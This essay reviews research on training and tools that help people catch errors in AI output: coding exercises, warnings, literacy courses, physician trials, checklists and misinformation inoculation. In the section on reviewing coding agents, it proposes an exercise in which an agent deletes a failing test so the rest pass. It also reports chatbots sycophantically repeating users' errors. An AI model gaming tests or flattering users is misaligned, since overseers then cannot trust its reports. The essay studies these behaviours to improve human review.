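Some programs have no obvious right answer to test against. In *Who's the Leader?*, Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) gave eight people with basic knowledge of machine learning a program that predicted who had a high income. The researchers had planted three problems in it, including splitting the data into training and test sets without shuffling it first. Participants could use ChatGPT and see how well the program predicted, but they didn't know how well it should predict.

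Two of the eight participants solved all three problems. The original program scored 0.16 on a measure of accuracy, and the best achievable score was about 0.32. Participants' final programs scored between 0 and 0.28, so at least one person made the program worse.

Participants who did well on a quiz about machine learning also produced better programs (a correlation of 0.93, though from only eight people). Those who asked ChatGPT specific questions based on their own ideas generally did better than those who asked what was wrong and followed its suggestions. But having an idea wasn't enough. One participant asked for code to put the data on a standard scale, which this kind of model doesn't need, and ChatGPT supplied it without objecting. Participants needed to know more about machine learning, so a course on writing tests wouldn't have solved this problem.

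An AI system that writes both the code and its tests may build the same misunderstanding of the task into both. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) studied 86 Python programmers who judged AI-written assertions, which are statements of what should be true when a program runs. The programmers judged them poorly and were too confident in their judgments. Plain-language explanations did not help overall. A true assertion can still be of little use. For example, "the sorted list has as many numbers as the original" is also true of the faulty sorting function.

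Teachers could have students write their own tests and have an AI system comment on them. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* compares a tool of this kind, TestCompass, with a general assistant that writes the tests. Novices using TestCompass spent more time developing and checking tests, while those using the general assistant spent more time interacting with the assistant. More time on testing gives students more practice, but they may not have learned more.

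*How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (Ardic, Le Dilavrec and Zaidman, 2025) found no significant difference in test quality based on whether the idea or the code for a test came from the student or the AI system. The study measured quality partly by planting many small faults in a program and counting how many the tests caught. This is a good way to score test-writing, but with 12 students the study could have detected only a very large difference.

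The order in which students work and get help may matter more. *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* describes a randomised experiment with 97 graduate students who wrote hints for fixing incorrect code. Those who wrote a hint first and then revised it using an AI-written one produced better hints than those who worked alone or could ask for AI help at any time. They also identified mistakes that students struggled to find without AI. They had the AI's help when they wrote their final hints, though, so it isn't clear that they would find more mistakes on their own later.

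### Reviewing the work of coding agents

Most of these exercises involve a single function or a small program, but a coding agent can write a whole application. *Is This Code Mine?* followed 18 pairs of students who built applications with agents. The students were supposed to stay in control by writing specifications of what the software should do, but the agents wrote 69% of the specifications. Most students said they couldn't explain the code to a colleague or change it without the agent. They would have had trouble locating a fault in it, and a specification written by the agent is a poor standard for judging its work.

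Students may not pick up better habits from professional projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* examines 33,596 changes that AI agents proposed to popular software projects. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and only about 16% had a recorded review that involved a person. Some people may have read the changes without commenting.

Agents also run commands, delete files and install other software. *From Delegation to Action Approval* points out that the effects of these actions may never appear in the code, so a reviewer could read every line and still miss them. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* proposes, but does not test, a curriculum that teaches students to inspect an agent's changes, interpret the test results, look for side effects and plan how to undo the damage.

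Teachers could adapt planted faults to this kind of review. They might give students a record of an agent's work on the faulty sorting function, in which the agent deleted the test that used the list 1, 2, 3 to get the tests to pass. A student who looked only at the results would see every remaining test pass.

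## Does instruction in critical evaluation help?

People who check AI output at work probably get general instruction far more often than practice finding planted errors. They may see a notice that the system can make mistakes, attend a lecture on how it works, or take a course in AI literacy, which covers what AI systems can do, where they fail and how to judge their output. Some courses also teach people to check claims against other sources.

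Knowing that AI makes mistakes may not help people catch a particular one, although much of this teaching is based on the assumption that it will. The charity manager may know that chatbots get figures wrong, but this risk applies equally to every figure in the summary, so knowing about it gives the manager little reason to look up the 14%.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes three things that studies often conflate: skepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it, successfully or not) and reliance (letting the answer affect a decision). Nearly all the studies it reviewed measured reliance, but few measured skepticism or verification directly. So when a course fails, it is often unclear whether people never doubted the answer, doubted it but didn't check, or checked and missed the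 error.

### Warnings

The simplest instruction is the line that ChatGPT shows its users: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu tested it on 186 medical students in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (2026). The students chose between two diagnoses, read an argument attributed to ChatGPT for the diagnosis they had rejected, and could then change their answer. They changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the warning and 15.3% without it.

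This is weaker evidence against warnings than the title suggests. The researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so the advice contained no clear error to catch. Students also rarely took the advice, so a warning could do little to reduce their reliance on it. The result is also imprecise, since the warning could have halved the odds of a change or doubled them.

A longer warning can lower people's trust in AI-generated text without making them less likely to accept its claims. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025), American adults read a misleading article, written with ChatGPT, that argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some participants first read a warning explaining why AI-generated text can be biased or false. It lowered their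 trust in AI-generated information, but they agreed with the article's claims about as much as participants who hadn't read the warning. ChatGPT's own one-line disclaimer had no detectable effect on trust or agreement.

In a second experiment, with 620 people, the article cited invented experts and statistics, and the passage warned that AI tools invent both. Trust fell again, and the article's influence may have fallen slightly too (0.25 standard deviations, p = 0.07). A 77-word correction after the article reduced its influence by 0.36 standard deviations. The correction said that fact-checkers had found the article misleading, and it summarised the criticisms of the theory. The difference between the effects of the warning and the correction could be due to chance, but the article did not detectably influence people who got both.

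Spearing and colleagues suggest that the people they warned didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. Novices are usually in the same position. The correction relied on someone else having already found the errors, so it isn't a solution for reviewers.

Telling people to be sceptical can make them worse at a task. In Peters and Scharlau's *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), 61 students in a laboratory and 70 people online classified either geometric shapes or real and fake images, with advice they believed came from an AI system. Partway through, the advice became much less accurate. Half the participants were told to stay sceptical and review each piece of advice, and they performed worse than those given neutral instructions. They had no source to check the advice against, so their extra doubt could easily lead them to reject good advice.

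There is some evidence that warnings help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people judged whether samples contained more dark or light cells, and a simulated AI system gave wrong advice on one type of sample. While they had the advice, people who had been warned about its errors misjudged 32% of those samples, against 35% for people who hadn't. People with no AI advice misjudged only 4%. In a second phase, which measured how far people had absorbed the system's bias, the figures were 15% with the warning and 24% without. The warning apparently did more to stop people learning the mistake than to stop them accepting it.

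Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. They describe a 400-person experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) that tested a constant disclaimer and two other measures. Each reduced reliance on wrong answers in at least some conditions, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. Descriptions of where a particular system fails look more promising in the review, although people who were given the lessons about GPT-3.5's weaknesses predicted its failures better without answering more questions correctly.

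### Lessons on how AI works

Explaining why AI makes mistakes might help more than just warning that it does. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested such an explanation on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. About half read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. The others read only a general introduction. All the students then solved eight maths puzzles, each shown with a real ChatGPT answer and its reasoning. Four of the answers were wrong.

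| | Rejected wrong answers | Rejected correct answers | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 44.1% | 19.1% | 0.73 | +0.51 |
| AI literacy text | 51.3% | 36.8% | 0.37 | +0.15 |

The last two columns are estimates from the group averages. Students who read the AI literacy text rejected more incorrect answers, but their rejections of correct answers increased by more. This result looks similar to Course A's at the hypothetical charity, or slightly worse.

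The groups were small, so the apparent fall in sensitivity may be due to chance. So may the lack of a clear gain in catching errors, since the results are compatible with anything from a 10-point fall to a 25-point rise in the rejection of wrong answers. Puppart and Aru also cite two earlier experiments with simulated AI systems in which short texts did reduce reliance on wrong advice. Their own study gives better evidence that the text led people to reject more correct answers, as that increase was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025).

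Many students who rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers seem to have doubted them without working out what was wrong. After rejecting an answer, students chose from four others. Across both groups, they rejected wrong answers 69 times and then picked the right one 22 times, or 32%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The puzzles came from a contest for 13- and 14-year-olds, so most of these students probably could have solved them with enough effort.

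A longer lesson with practice did better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail. The pupils also practised predicting whether a prompt would get a satisfactory answer, judging the answer and following it up. Two days later, they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half the prompts left out important information, so the chatbot tended to give a generic or incomplete answer.

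When pupils used one of these poor prompts, those who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for those who had not. Their judgements of whether an answer was correct also corresponded more closely to the quality of the prompt, and their final answers scored slightly higher (11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3).

The 116 pupils were assigned by timetable rather than at random, with whole classes either attending the workshop or not. Another 27 pupils attended but missed the test. If the classes that attended were stronger, that could explain some of the difference in scores, but it would less easily explain why they asked twice as many follow-up questions. The fault was also fairly easy to spot, since pupils could see that the answer was too vague by comparing it with the question. The workshop did not cover checking facts against outside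 sources.

### Doctors after a 20-hour course

The most extensive course in these trials lasted 20 hours and covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate AI output critically. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed the course.

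The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult their usual reference works and recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could see GPT-4o's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, these errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

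Three physicians who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the answers. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. Doctors who received sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctor's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% of cases with the errors.

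These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the whole loss came from the other three, and doctors with faulty advice had the right leading diagnosis in only about 62% of them. Even that figure overstates how well they checked the advice, because it includes any doctors who never opened the recommendation and so could not be misled by it.

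The trial shows that wrong advice still does considerable harm after 20 hours of training. It can't show how much the training helped, because every doctor had taken the course. If untrained doctors would have lost 28 points from the same errors, the course halved the damage, but if they would have lost 14, as the trained doctors did, it achieved nothing. To find out, researchers would need to give sound and faulty advice to untrained doctors as well, and compare the two losses. Two other trials don't provide this comparison either, because all their doctors had also had AI training. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an earlier trial with 60 doctors, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of confidence signals with 72.

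Doctors know medicine, although they may be new to checking AI. They could have diagnosed most of these cases without help, and they had reference works. The same course would give a novice general advice on evaluating AI output but not the medical knowledge needed to apply it, so the loss would probably be larger for novices.

### What people report and what they catch

Many courses are judged by what people say they have learned. A course judged only this way could look successful without improving anyone's checking. In the Estonian study, readers of the AI literacy text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Among the French pupils, Clerc and colleagues found practically no correlation (0.01) between scores on a questionnaire about generative AI and performance on the science problems.

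In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) went beyond questionnaires but did not measure whether people caught errors. They recruited 313 American adults and analysed the results of 274. One group played the part of a language model in training, predicting the next word and choosing the responses that people would prefer. The other watched a video on the history of AI. The role-players rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 in the video group. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups.

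Participants then talked with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to give to a charity, hand over money for no stated reason or book a featured hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower for the role-players. But the chatbot was less successful with them in all three situations, including the appeal for a genuine charity, so the course may have made people harder to persuade in general. Participants did not have to find a false statement in any of the three tasks.

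Other training addresses errors that begin with the user. Chatbots tend to agree with people, which researchers call sycophancy, so if a reviewer asks a leading question, the chatbot may repeat the reviewer's own mistake. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by usefulness for survival, discuss the ranking with GPT-4o and then submit a final version. Everyone watched a video that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned five general tips for writing prompts, and the other learned five ways to counter sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism.

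After people were trained to counter flattery, the chatbot was much less likely to put their wrong choices in the same positions as they had. It still repeated the wrong choices about as often, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. The training made the chatbot's advice somewhat more independent but didn't make people better at judging it. Because both groups had heard about sycophancy, the experiment tests only the added effect of the specific techniques.

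Instruction can also be useful without improving error detection, by teaching people which questions not to ask AI. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested a short animation and a set of images on Australians without a university education. Both reduced people's intention to ask ChatGPT about higher-risk health problems, but not about lower-risk ones. This response is more selective than general distrust, though people may not act on their intentions.

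### Looking elsewhere

Lateral reading is a more specific skill, in which readers check a claim by leaving the page to see what other sources say. *ReadProbe* (2023) describes the study it comes from, in which Wineburg and McGrew compared how students, historians and professional fact-checkers judged online information. The students and historians read through the page they were on, while the fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs to search and reached more accurate conclusions in less time.

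The historians' performance suggests that a good method of checking can matter more than academic training, which is encouraging for novices. Lateral reading also avoids the main weakness of close reading, that a false page can look as good as a true one. *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, a study of teaching the method in a civics course, contrasts it with checklists that keep readers on the original page.

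Instruction in critical evaluation seems to help. *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education* cites several studies in which lessons in ordinary classrooms helped students evaluate digital information more like fact-checkers. It also notes that Swedish students who think they are good at judging online sources may find this kind of checking especially difficult, which is another reason not to rely on self-reports.

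These lessons concern websites and news, and only part of the method carries over to AI output. A fact-checker often begins by finding out who runs a site, and can dismiss everything on it if a lobby group does. That doesn't work for a chatbot, because the true and false statements in a summary come from the same system. The reviewer has to choose which claims to check and then check them one at a time, which takes much longer. The charity manager's best source is the housing report itself. Lateral reading would help more with a claim that has no source attached, such as a statement about what the law requires of landlords.

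Access to other sources is not enough for people to catch errors. The people learning statistics from a faulty chatbot had a textbook and search engines, yet reported few of its errors. Lessons in lateral reading might have given them the habit of using those sources, but they would also have needed to understand the textbook well enough to notice when the chatbot contradicted it.

### Does checking good work teach people to trust it?

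Many institutions now tell people to verify everything AI produces. Rowe (2026), in *"Always verify AI" trains students to trust it more, not less*, argues that this advice backfires as AI improves. Teachers hope students will learn to be wary by finding mistakes, but better models make fewer mistakes, and those that remain are fluent, plausible and hard to catch. A student who finds nothing wrong becomes more trusting, even if they missed an error. Checking also takes effort and is rarely rewarded, so the habit fades. Rowe calls this an "extinction schedule", after the way a learned behaviour dies out when rewards stop.

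Some of the extra trust is justified, since it makes sense to trust a better model more. But missed errors make a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and a student catches 15% of the errors. In 1,000 answers, the student finds seven or eight of the 50 errors, so the chatbot appears to be wrong less than 1% of the time.

Peters and Scharlau's experiments and the interviews with programmers both fit this account. In the experiments, people's trust in the advice rose and their distrust fell after its quality had declined, even among those told to stay sceptical. In the interviews, some programmers said they checked less once a system had done well a few times. Neither result shows that telling people to verify makes them more trusting than giving them no instruction, which is the stronger claim in Rowe's title. Testing that would require a group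 that used the same system without being told to check it.

Rowe ends by asking whether a verification exercise rewards checking, and planting errors is one way to make sure it does. If a teacher put 50 planted errors into the 1,000 answers and revealed each one afterwards, the student would learn of about 57 errors instead of seven or eight. The chatbot would then appear to be wrong about 6% of the time, close to the true rate of 5%. The student would also hear about the planted errors they had missed, whereas they learn nothing from an ordinary error they miss. The habit of checking might even last for a while after the exercise, as it did for the process-control students who had seen one early failure.

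Students who know that a teacher planted errors in a chatbot's work may blame the teacher and go on trusting the chatbot. Using mistakes the chatbot really made, and telling students so, would help. Planting too many errors would make students reject good work. And if students can find every planted error, they may come to believe that careful checking finds everything.

Rowe would rather teach people to distinguish claims they can check themselves from those they can only take on trust. Exercises with planted errors could also teach this by including some errors that only an expert could confirm and giving people credit for asking an expert.

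## Do checklists and prompts during review help?

Exercises and courses are meant to change what reviewers know or do by habit. An organisation can also give people help while they review, such as a list of checks beside the summary. This help doesn't depend on reviewers remembering a course, but it may work only while it is there. Most experiments measure what people catch while using an aid, and few test them again without it.

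A checklist lists things to look for or steps to carry out. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can proceed, such as a question they must answer before accepting a draft. Highlighting marks the passages that seem most likely to need attention.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and many said they already check AI output, for example by comparing it with other online sources. But they may check the wrong thing, as the programmers with coding agents often did, so a good checklist or prompt would direct them to what needs checking.

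### Highlighting possible errors

The consulting firm Accenture and MIT researchers tested highlighting on 140 of the firm's research professionals, according to *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024). Participants had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, using as much of ChatGPT's drafts as they liked. One group saw plain drafts. Another saw possibly false statements highlighted in orange and, below the draft, a note in blue listing anything in the prompt that the draft had left out. A third group saw all this plus purple highlighting on text that matched the prompt or other sources.

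MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports that people whose drafts had no highlighting missed 31% more errors than the other groups in the first summary and 10% more in the second. They found 17% of the omissions, compared with 54% for people who saw orange and blue highlighting and 48% for people who also saw purple. The purple highlighting seems to have added time without helping. People who saw it took 43% longer than the group without highlighting on one summary and 61% longer on the other, while orange and blue alone added no significant time.

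The gain in catching omissions is less impressive than it looks, because the tool displayed the missing material. People still overlooked about half of the omissions. The highlighting was also probably better than a real product's would be, since people helped to produce it. Confidence signals from another AI model likewise depend on how good that model is.

The researchers also planted some errors that they did not highlight. The article does not report how many of these each group caught, so it does not show whether people read unhighlighted text less carefully. The whole improvement may have come from highlighted errors.

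Afterwards, about the same share of each of the three groups said they had become more aware of which errors to look for. Stackpole, in *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, quotes MIT researcher Gosline, who sees this as a sign of overconfidence. The similar answers may just mean that people learned nothing from the highlighting that they could use without it.

### Questions to answer before accepting a draft

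Some AI systems show users a plan of the steps they will take. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan help people notice when it is wrong. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, and showed everyone the same plans and drafts from GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), and the drafts followed those faulty plans.

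Participants rated how ready the work was, completed their group's exercise, then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. One group had to choose a step of the plan and say what the AI must have assumed. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and the control group just clicked "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues counted feedback as accurate if it identified the planted error, or if it reported no error when there was none.

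People who were asked about assumptions gave the most accurate feedback and accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but they reliably outperformed only those asked what would happen if a step failed. No question, alone or combined, led to reliably better results than the "Proceed" button. People found the two questions together the most helpful, though their results were no better.

A second analysis makes even this result hard to interpret. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues estimate that feedback was accurate 33% of the time in the assumptions group, 42% with both questions, 52% in the control group and 58% in the what-if group. This reverses the unadjusted order. People also did better on tasks with planted errors in the adjusted analysis, but worse in the unadjusted results. Counting wrong answers as right in the adjusted analysis would explain both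 reversals, but Ghosh and colleagues describe the two sets of results as consistent. For now, the experiment is poor evidence that any of the questions help.

The control group was also a demanding comparison. Its members had to rate each draft twice and write feedback on it, with a possible bonus for good feedback, so they already had reasons to think. Someone approving summaries at work may not have any such reasons.

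Interviews with 12 other people suggest how a question could help. One participant had skimmed a draft and didn't know how to start checking it. When asked about assumptions, they went back to the plan and noticed that the AI seemed to rely on information missing from the source. Others reopened source documents they had barely looked at, which is what the charity manager needs to do to catch the 14%.

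### Checklists, scenarios and plain instructions

Long before chatbots existed, Porter and Votta compared ways to review descriptions of what a program should do in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*. Working in teams of three, 48 graduate students and 18 professional developers looked for faults in two documents. The documents had 42 and 26 known faults, none of them planted.

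Unguided reviewers had only a list of general fault categories. Checklist reviewers also had detailed questions, such as "Are all interfaces clearly defined?" Each scenario reviewer followed a procedure for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions, and teammates had different procedures. The table shows the average share of faults that teams found, calculated from the individual team results.

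| Method | Students | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 37% | 25% |
| Checklist | 33% | 16% |
| Scenarios | 51% | 38% |

Checklists did no better than unguided reading, and may have done worse. Porter and Votta argue that checklist questions are too general and don't tell reviewers how to find the answers. The scenarios did tell reviewers how, but they also divided the work among the team, so we can't tell how much the guidance and the division of work each helped. Only six professional teams took part, and none of the experiment's measures counted false alarms.

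In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues studied a related method in which each reviewer reads from a particular point of view, such as a tester's or a user's. Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) report in *Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?* that some later studies found such methods better than checklists, while others found no advantage.

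A plain instruction can sometimes help as much as a checklist. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, mostly professional developers, to review code with two planted security faults. One could write users' private details to a log file, and the other was the use of MD5, an outdated way of scrambling passwords.

| What reviewers received | Found the log fault | Found the MD5 fault |
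|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 3% | 21% |
| Instruction to look for security faults | 46% | 61% |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist for this code | 46% | 68% |

The instruction to look for security faults made a large difference. The checklists had no statistically significant further effect, even though both included items that pointed to the faults. General warnings about AI have done much less than the instruction, which was more specific than "check important info" and went to reviewers who mostly knew enough about security to act on it. Most of those who missed the MD5 fault said they lacked the knowledge or experience to recognise it, and novices would lack it more often.

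Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues tested checklists on 67 developers, most of whom rarely reviewed code. People without guidance found 7.0% of the defects, people with a checklist found 9.7%, and people whose software led them through the checklist step by step found 7.3%. These differences could easily be due to chance. Every group missed more than 90% of the defects, so the task may have been too hard for either aid to show a benefit.

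No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether people catch more errors in AI output with a checklist than without one. *ISTQB Certifications Under the Lens* (2026), a review of research on qualifications for software testers, describes one such checklist. Its researchers asked GPT which kinds of error it makes and matched each kind with a check, such as comparing GPT's paraphrases with the originals. The plan is sensible, but it isn't evidence that the checks catch more errors.

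In the nearest recent experiment, *Evaluating the Effects of Automated Test Results, Model Solutions, and Checklists*, Strickroth (2026) analysed 622 reviews that students on a first-semester programming course wrote of each other's code. Students with a checklist recognised 45% of the faulty programs, and students with no support recognised 33%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Students with the checklist also wrongly faulted more of the correct programs (11%, against 7%). These rates give a d′, which measures how well reviewers distinguish faulty programs from correct ones, of about 1.1 with the checklist and 1.0 without it, so most of the apparent gain came from students being more ready to find fault.

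Even a correct program to compare with didn't help. Students who had one recognised only 30% of the faulty work. In the few reviews where students downloaded the code, and so could run it, they recognised 71% of the faulty work and didn't fault any correct programs. Students who download the code may be better programmers anyway, but the result fits with the success of the scenarios, which also gave reviewers something to do.

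### A checklist for an AI-written research summary

A checklist for novices should therefore list actions rather than questions. The charity manager can reread the summary and answer yes to "Are the figures accurate?" But to "Recalculate the rent rise from the table", the manager has to open the report, where average rent went from, say, £850 to £885. The rise is 35 ÷ 850, or 4.1%, so the summary's 14% must be wrong.

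Here is a short list for someone reviewing an AI-written summary of research:

| Action | What it can reveal to a novice | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute one figure from numbers in the source | A misreported figure or faulty arithmetic | An error in any other figure, or a correct calculation from the wrong data |
| Open two cited sources and find the passage behind each claim | An invented reference, or a source that plainly contradicts the claim | A bad study that the summary describes accurately, or a subtle misreading of its methods |
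| List the source's main findings and warnings, then look for each in the summary | A missing finding or warning that the source states prominently | Relevant research that the summary never mentions, or a gap that only an expert would notice |

The first two actions are spot checks, which are better at exposing a summary that is unreliable throughout than at finding an isolated error. If one of 20 figures is wrong, recomputing one at random has a 5% chance of finding it. If one of 12 references is faulty, opening two at random has a 17% chance of finding it. If half of the references are faulty, the chance of finding at least one rises to 77%.

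The manager can improve these odds by checking the figure that matters most instead of a random one. In a funding application, that is probably the rent rise. If any check fails, the manager should check every figure and reference, because a document with one error is more likely to contain others.

It makes sense to list a report's main findings before reading the AI's summary. Accenture's researchers handed in summaries that were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's drafts, which suggests that people find it hard to think beyond a text once they've seen it. Someone who has already written down the report's warning about its small sample is more likely to notice if the summary omits it.

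All three actions require the sources. They also miss most of the errors that take subject knowledge to recognise, so a summary that passes may still be badly wrong. The form should include this warning, or reviewers may treat three ticks as proof that the summary is sound.

### Do checklists become routine or narrow people's attention?

People who use the same list every week may start ticking boxes without checking anything. Braz and colleagues' results show that people can complete a list and still miss a problem it mentions. Their software warned people about unanswered items, yet 19 of the 35 people with the longer checklist missed the log fault. Some may have ticked carelessly, and others may not have understood the item.

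There is little evidence on what happens after months of use. Ghosh and colleagues found that people asked about assumptions usually examined several steps of the plan when they had to examine only one, so they weren't treating the question as a formality. But the session was paid and lasted about an hour. In Strickroth's study, reviews tended to get shorter over the semester, but this happened across all kinds of support, so it can't be attributed to the checklist.

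A checklist that requires a result instead of a tick would be harder to fill in carelessly. The manager would write down the recalculated figure and copy out the sentence that supports each claim. Planting an occasional error would also show whether reviewers still do the checks.

The other objection is that people stop looking for anything that isn't on the list. Wurzel Gonçalves told Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, that a step-by-step checklist doesn't help with complex code because it "limits the individual approach". In one of the study's two complex tasks, people with the step-by-step checklist found 5.9% of the defects, compared with 8.6% for people with no guidance, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

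Porter and Votta's results suggest that a narrow focus doesn't have to be harmful. Their scenarios covered less than half of the known faults, but teams using them found more faults overall than other teams. One student team found 74% of the faults in one document, so it almost certainly found some that its scenarios didn't cover.

Two other experiments could have settled the question, but neither did. The Accenture article doesn't report separate results for the errors without highlighting. Braz and colleagues removed other problems from their code, so they couldn't measure whether people looking for security faults missed ordinary ones. An instruction to check figures might make the charity's staff less likely to notice a missing finding. If two people are available, one could check the figures and the other could check for omissions, much as Porter and Votta's teams divided up the kinds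 of fault.

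## How long do gains last?

A checklist works for as long as the reviewer has it at hand, but people have to remember what a course taught them. Most trials of training on AI output test people in the same session, so they don't measure how much of the gain lasts. Clerc and colleagues tested their French pupils two days after the workshop. Zhang and colleagues' students could still locate faults after a three-week break, but people, not AI, had written the programs. None of these studies tested whether people can still catch AI errors a month after training.

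Research on misinformation includes much larger trials, some with follow-up tests weeks or months later. In most of these trials, people judge posts or headlines without looking anything up. That is closer to judging a chatbot's summary by how it reads than to comparing it with its source.

### How inoculation works

Psychological inoculation is named after vaccination. People are warned that someone may try to mislead them, shown weakened examples of the misleading material, and told what is wrong with it. The warning is meant to motivate them to resist, and the examples are meant to teach them how. Researchers also call this prebunking because it comes before the misinformation, while debunking comes after.

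Some inoculations deal with a single false claim, for example, that scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the climate. Others teach people to recognize techniques that recur across many topics, such as frightening language. The lesson may be a text, a short video or a game.

In Bad News, the best-known game, the player produces misinformation on an imitation of Twitter and tries to gain followers without losing credibility. The game rewards six techniques: discrediting opponents, playing on emotions, setting groups against each other, impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling. Players who have used these techniques should find them easier to recognise elsewhere.

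### Do people get better at telling true from false?

We can't say how long a gain lasts without knowing what people gained, and researchers disagree about that. In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five studies of the games Bad News and Go Viral!, using ROC curves to separate sensitivity from response bias. Where the true and fake items were comparable, players had become more inclined to call any news false but no better at telling true from fake.

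In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) report that four teams of psychology students in Canada got the same result with new data. They tested 353 people, repeating an earlier experiment but with eight true tweets instead of three, alongside 24 false ones. Playing Bad News lowered belief in the false tweets by 0.58 standard deviations and in the true tweets by 0.51. Playing Tetris had no such effect. The area under the ROC curve, which measures how well people tell true tweets from false ones, did not detectably change.

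Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, followed up a study in which the game had seemed to work unusually well. The sensitivity of that study's 1,002 Indian participants had risen by 0.45 standard deviations, but everyone had judged one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues gave the same headlines to 150 people of Indian nationality and swapped the two sets for about half of them. The area under the curve was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Even people who saw the headlines in the original order did not improve, so an easier second set can't be the whole explanation for the earlier result. Each test had only two true headlines, so scores were imprecise.

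Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*. They reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious of news in general.

Another large analysis supports the critics. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants in a network meta-analysis, a method that compares several treatments at once, including some that no experiment has tested against each other. Inoculation made people stricter about what they accepted as true but no better at telling true from false.

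### Why the analyses disagree

The network meta-analysis's estimate for inoculation is less precise than its total sample size suggests. Only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis received inoculation, while the rest received another treatment, such as media literacy training, or none. Inoculation changed d′ by an estimated 0.002, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.13 to 0.14. The analysis also treated ratings at the midpoint of a scale as missing and excluded people with missing values, and it lost 28% of participants overall. Those who chose the midpoint may have been the least certain, and training might have helped them most.

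In the main analysis, only paying people for accuracy clearly improved discrimination, raising d′ by 0.20 without making people stricter. As with the logic puzzles, some people evidently performed below their ability when they had no stake in being accurate.

Simchon and colleagues had far more data on inoculation, but Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, notes that all of it came from their own research group. If the experiments share a flaw, adding more of them doesn't remove it. For example, the misinformation in the tests might have had clear but unrealistic signs of being false. Stafford knows of no such flaw and became more inclined to think inoculation works after reading the analysis.

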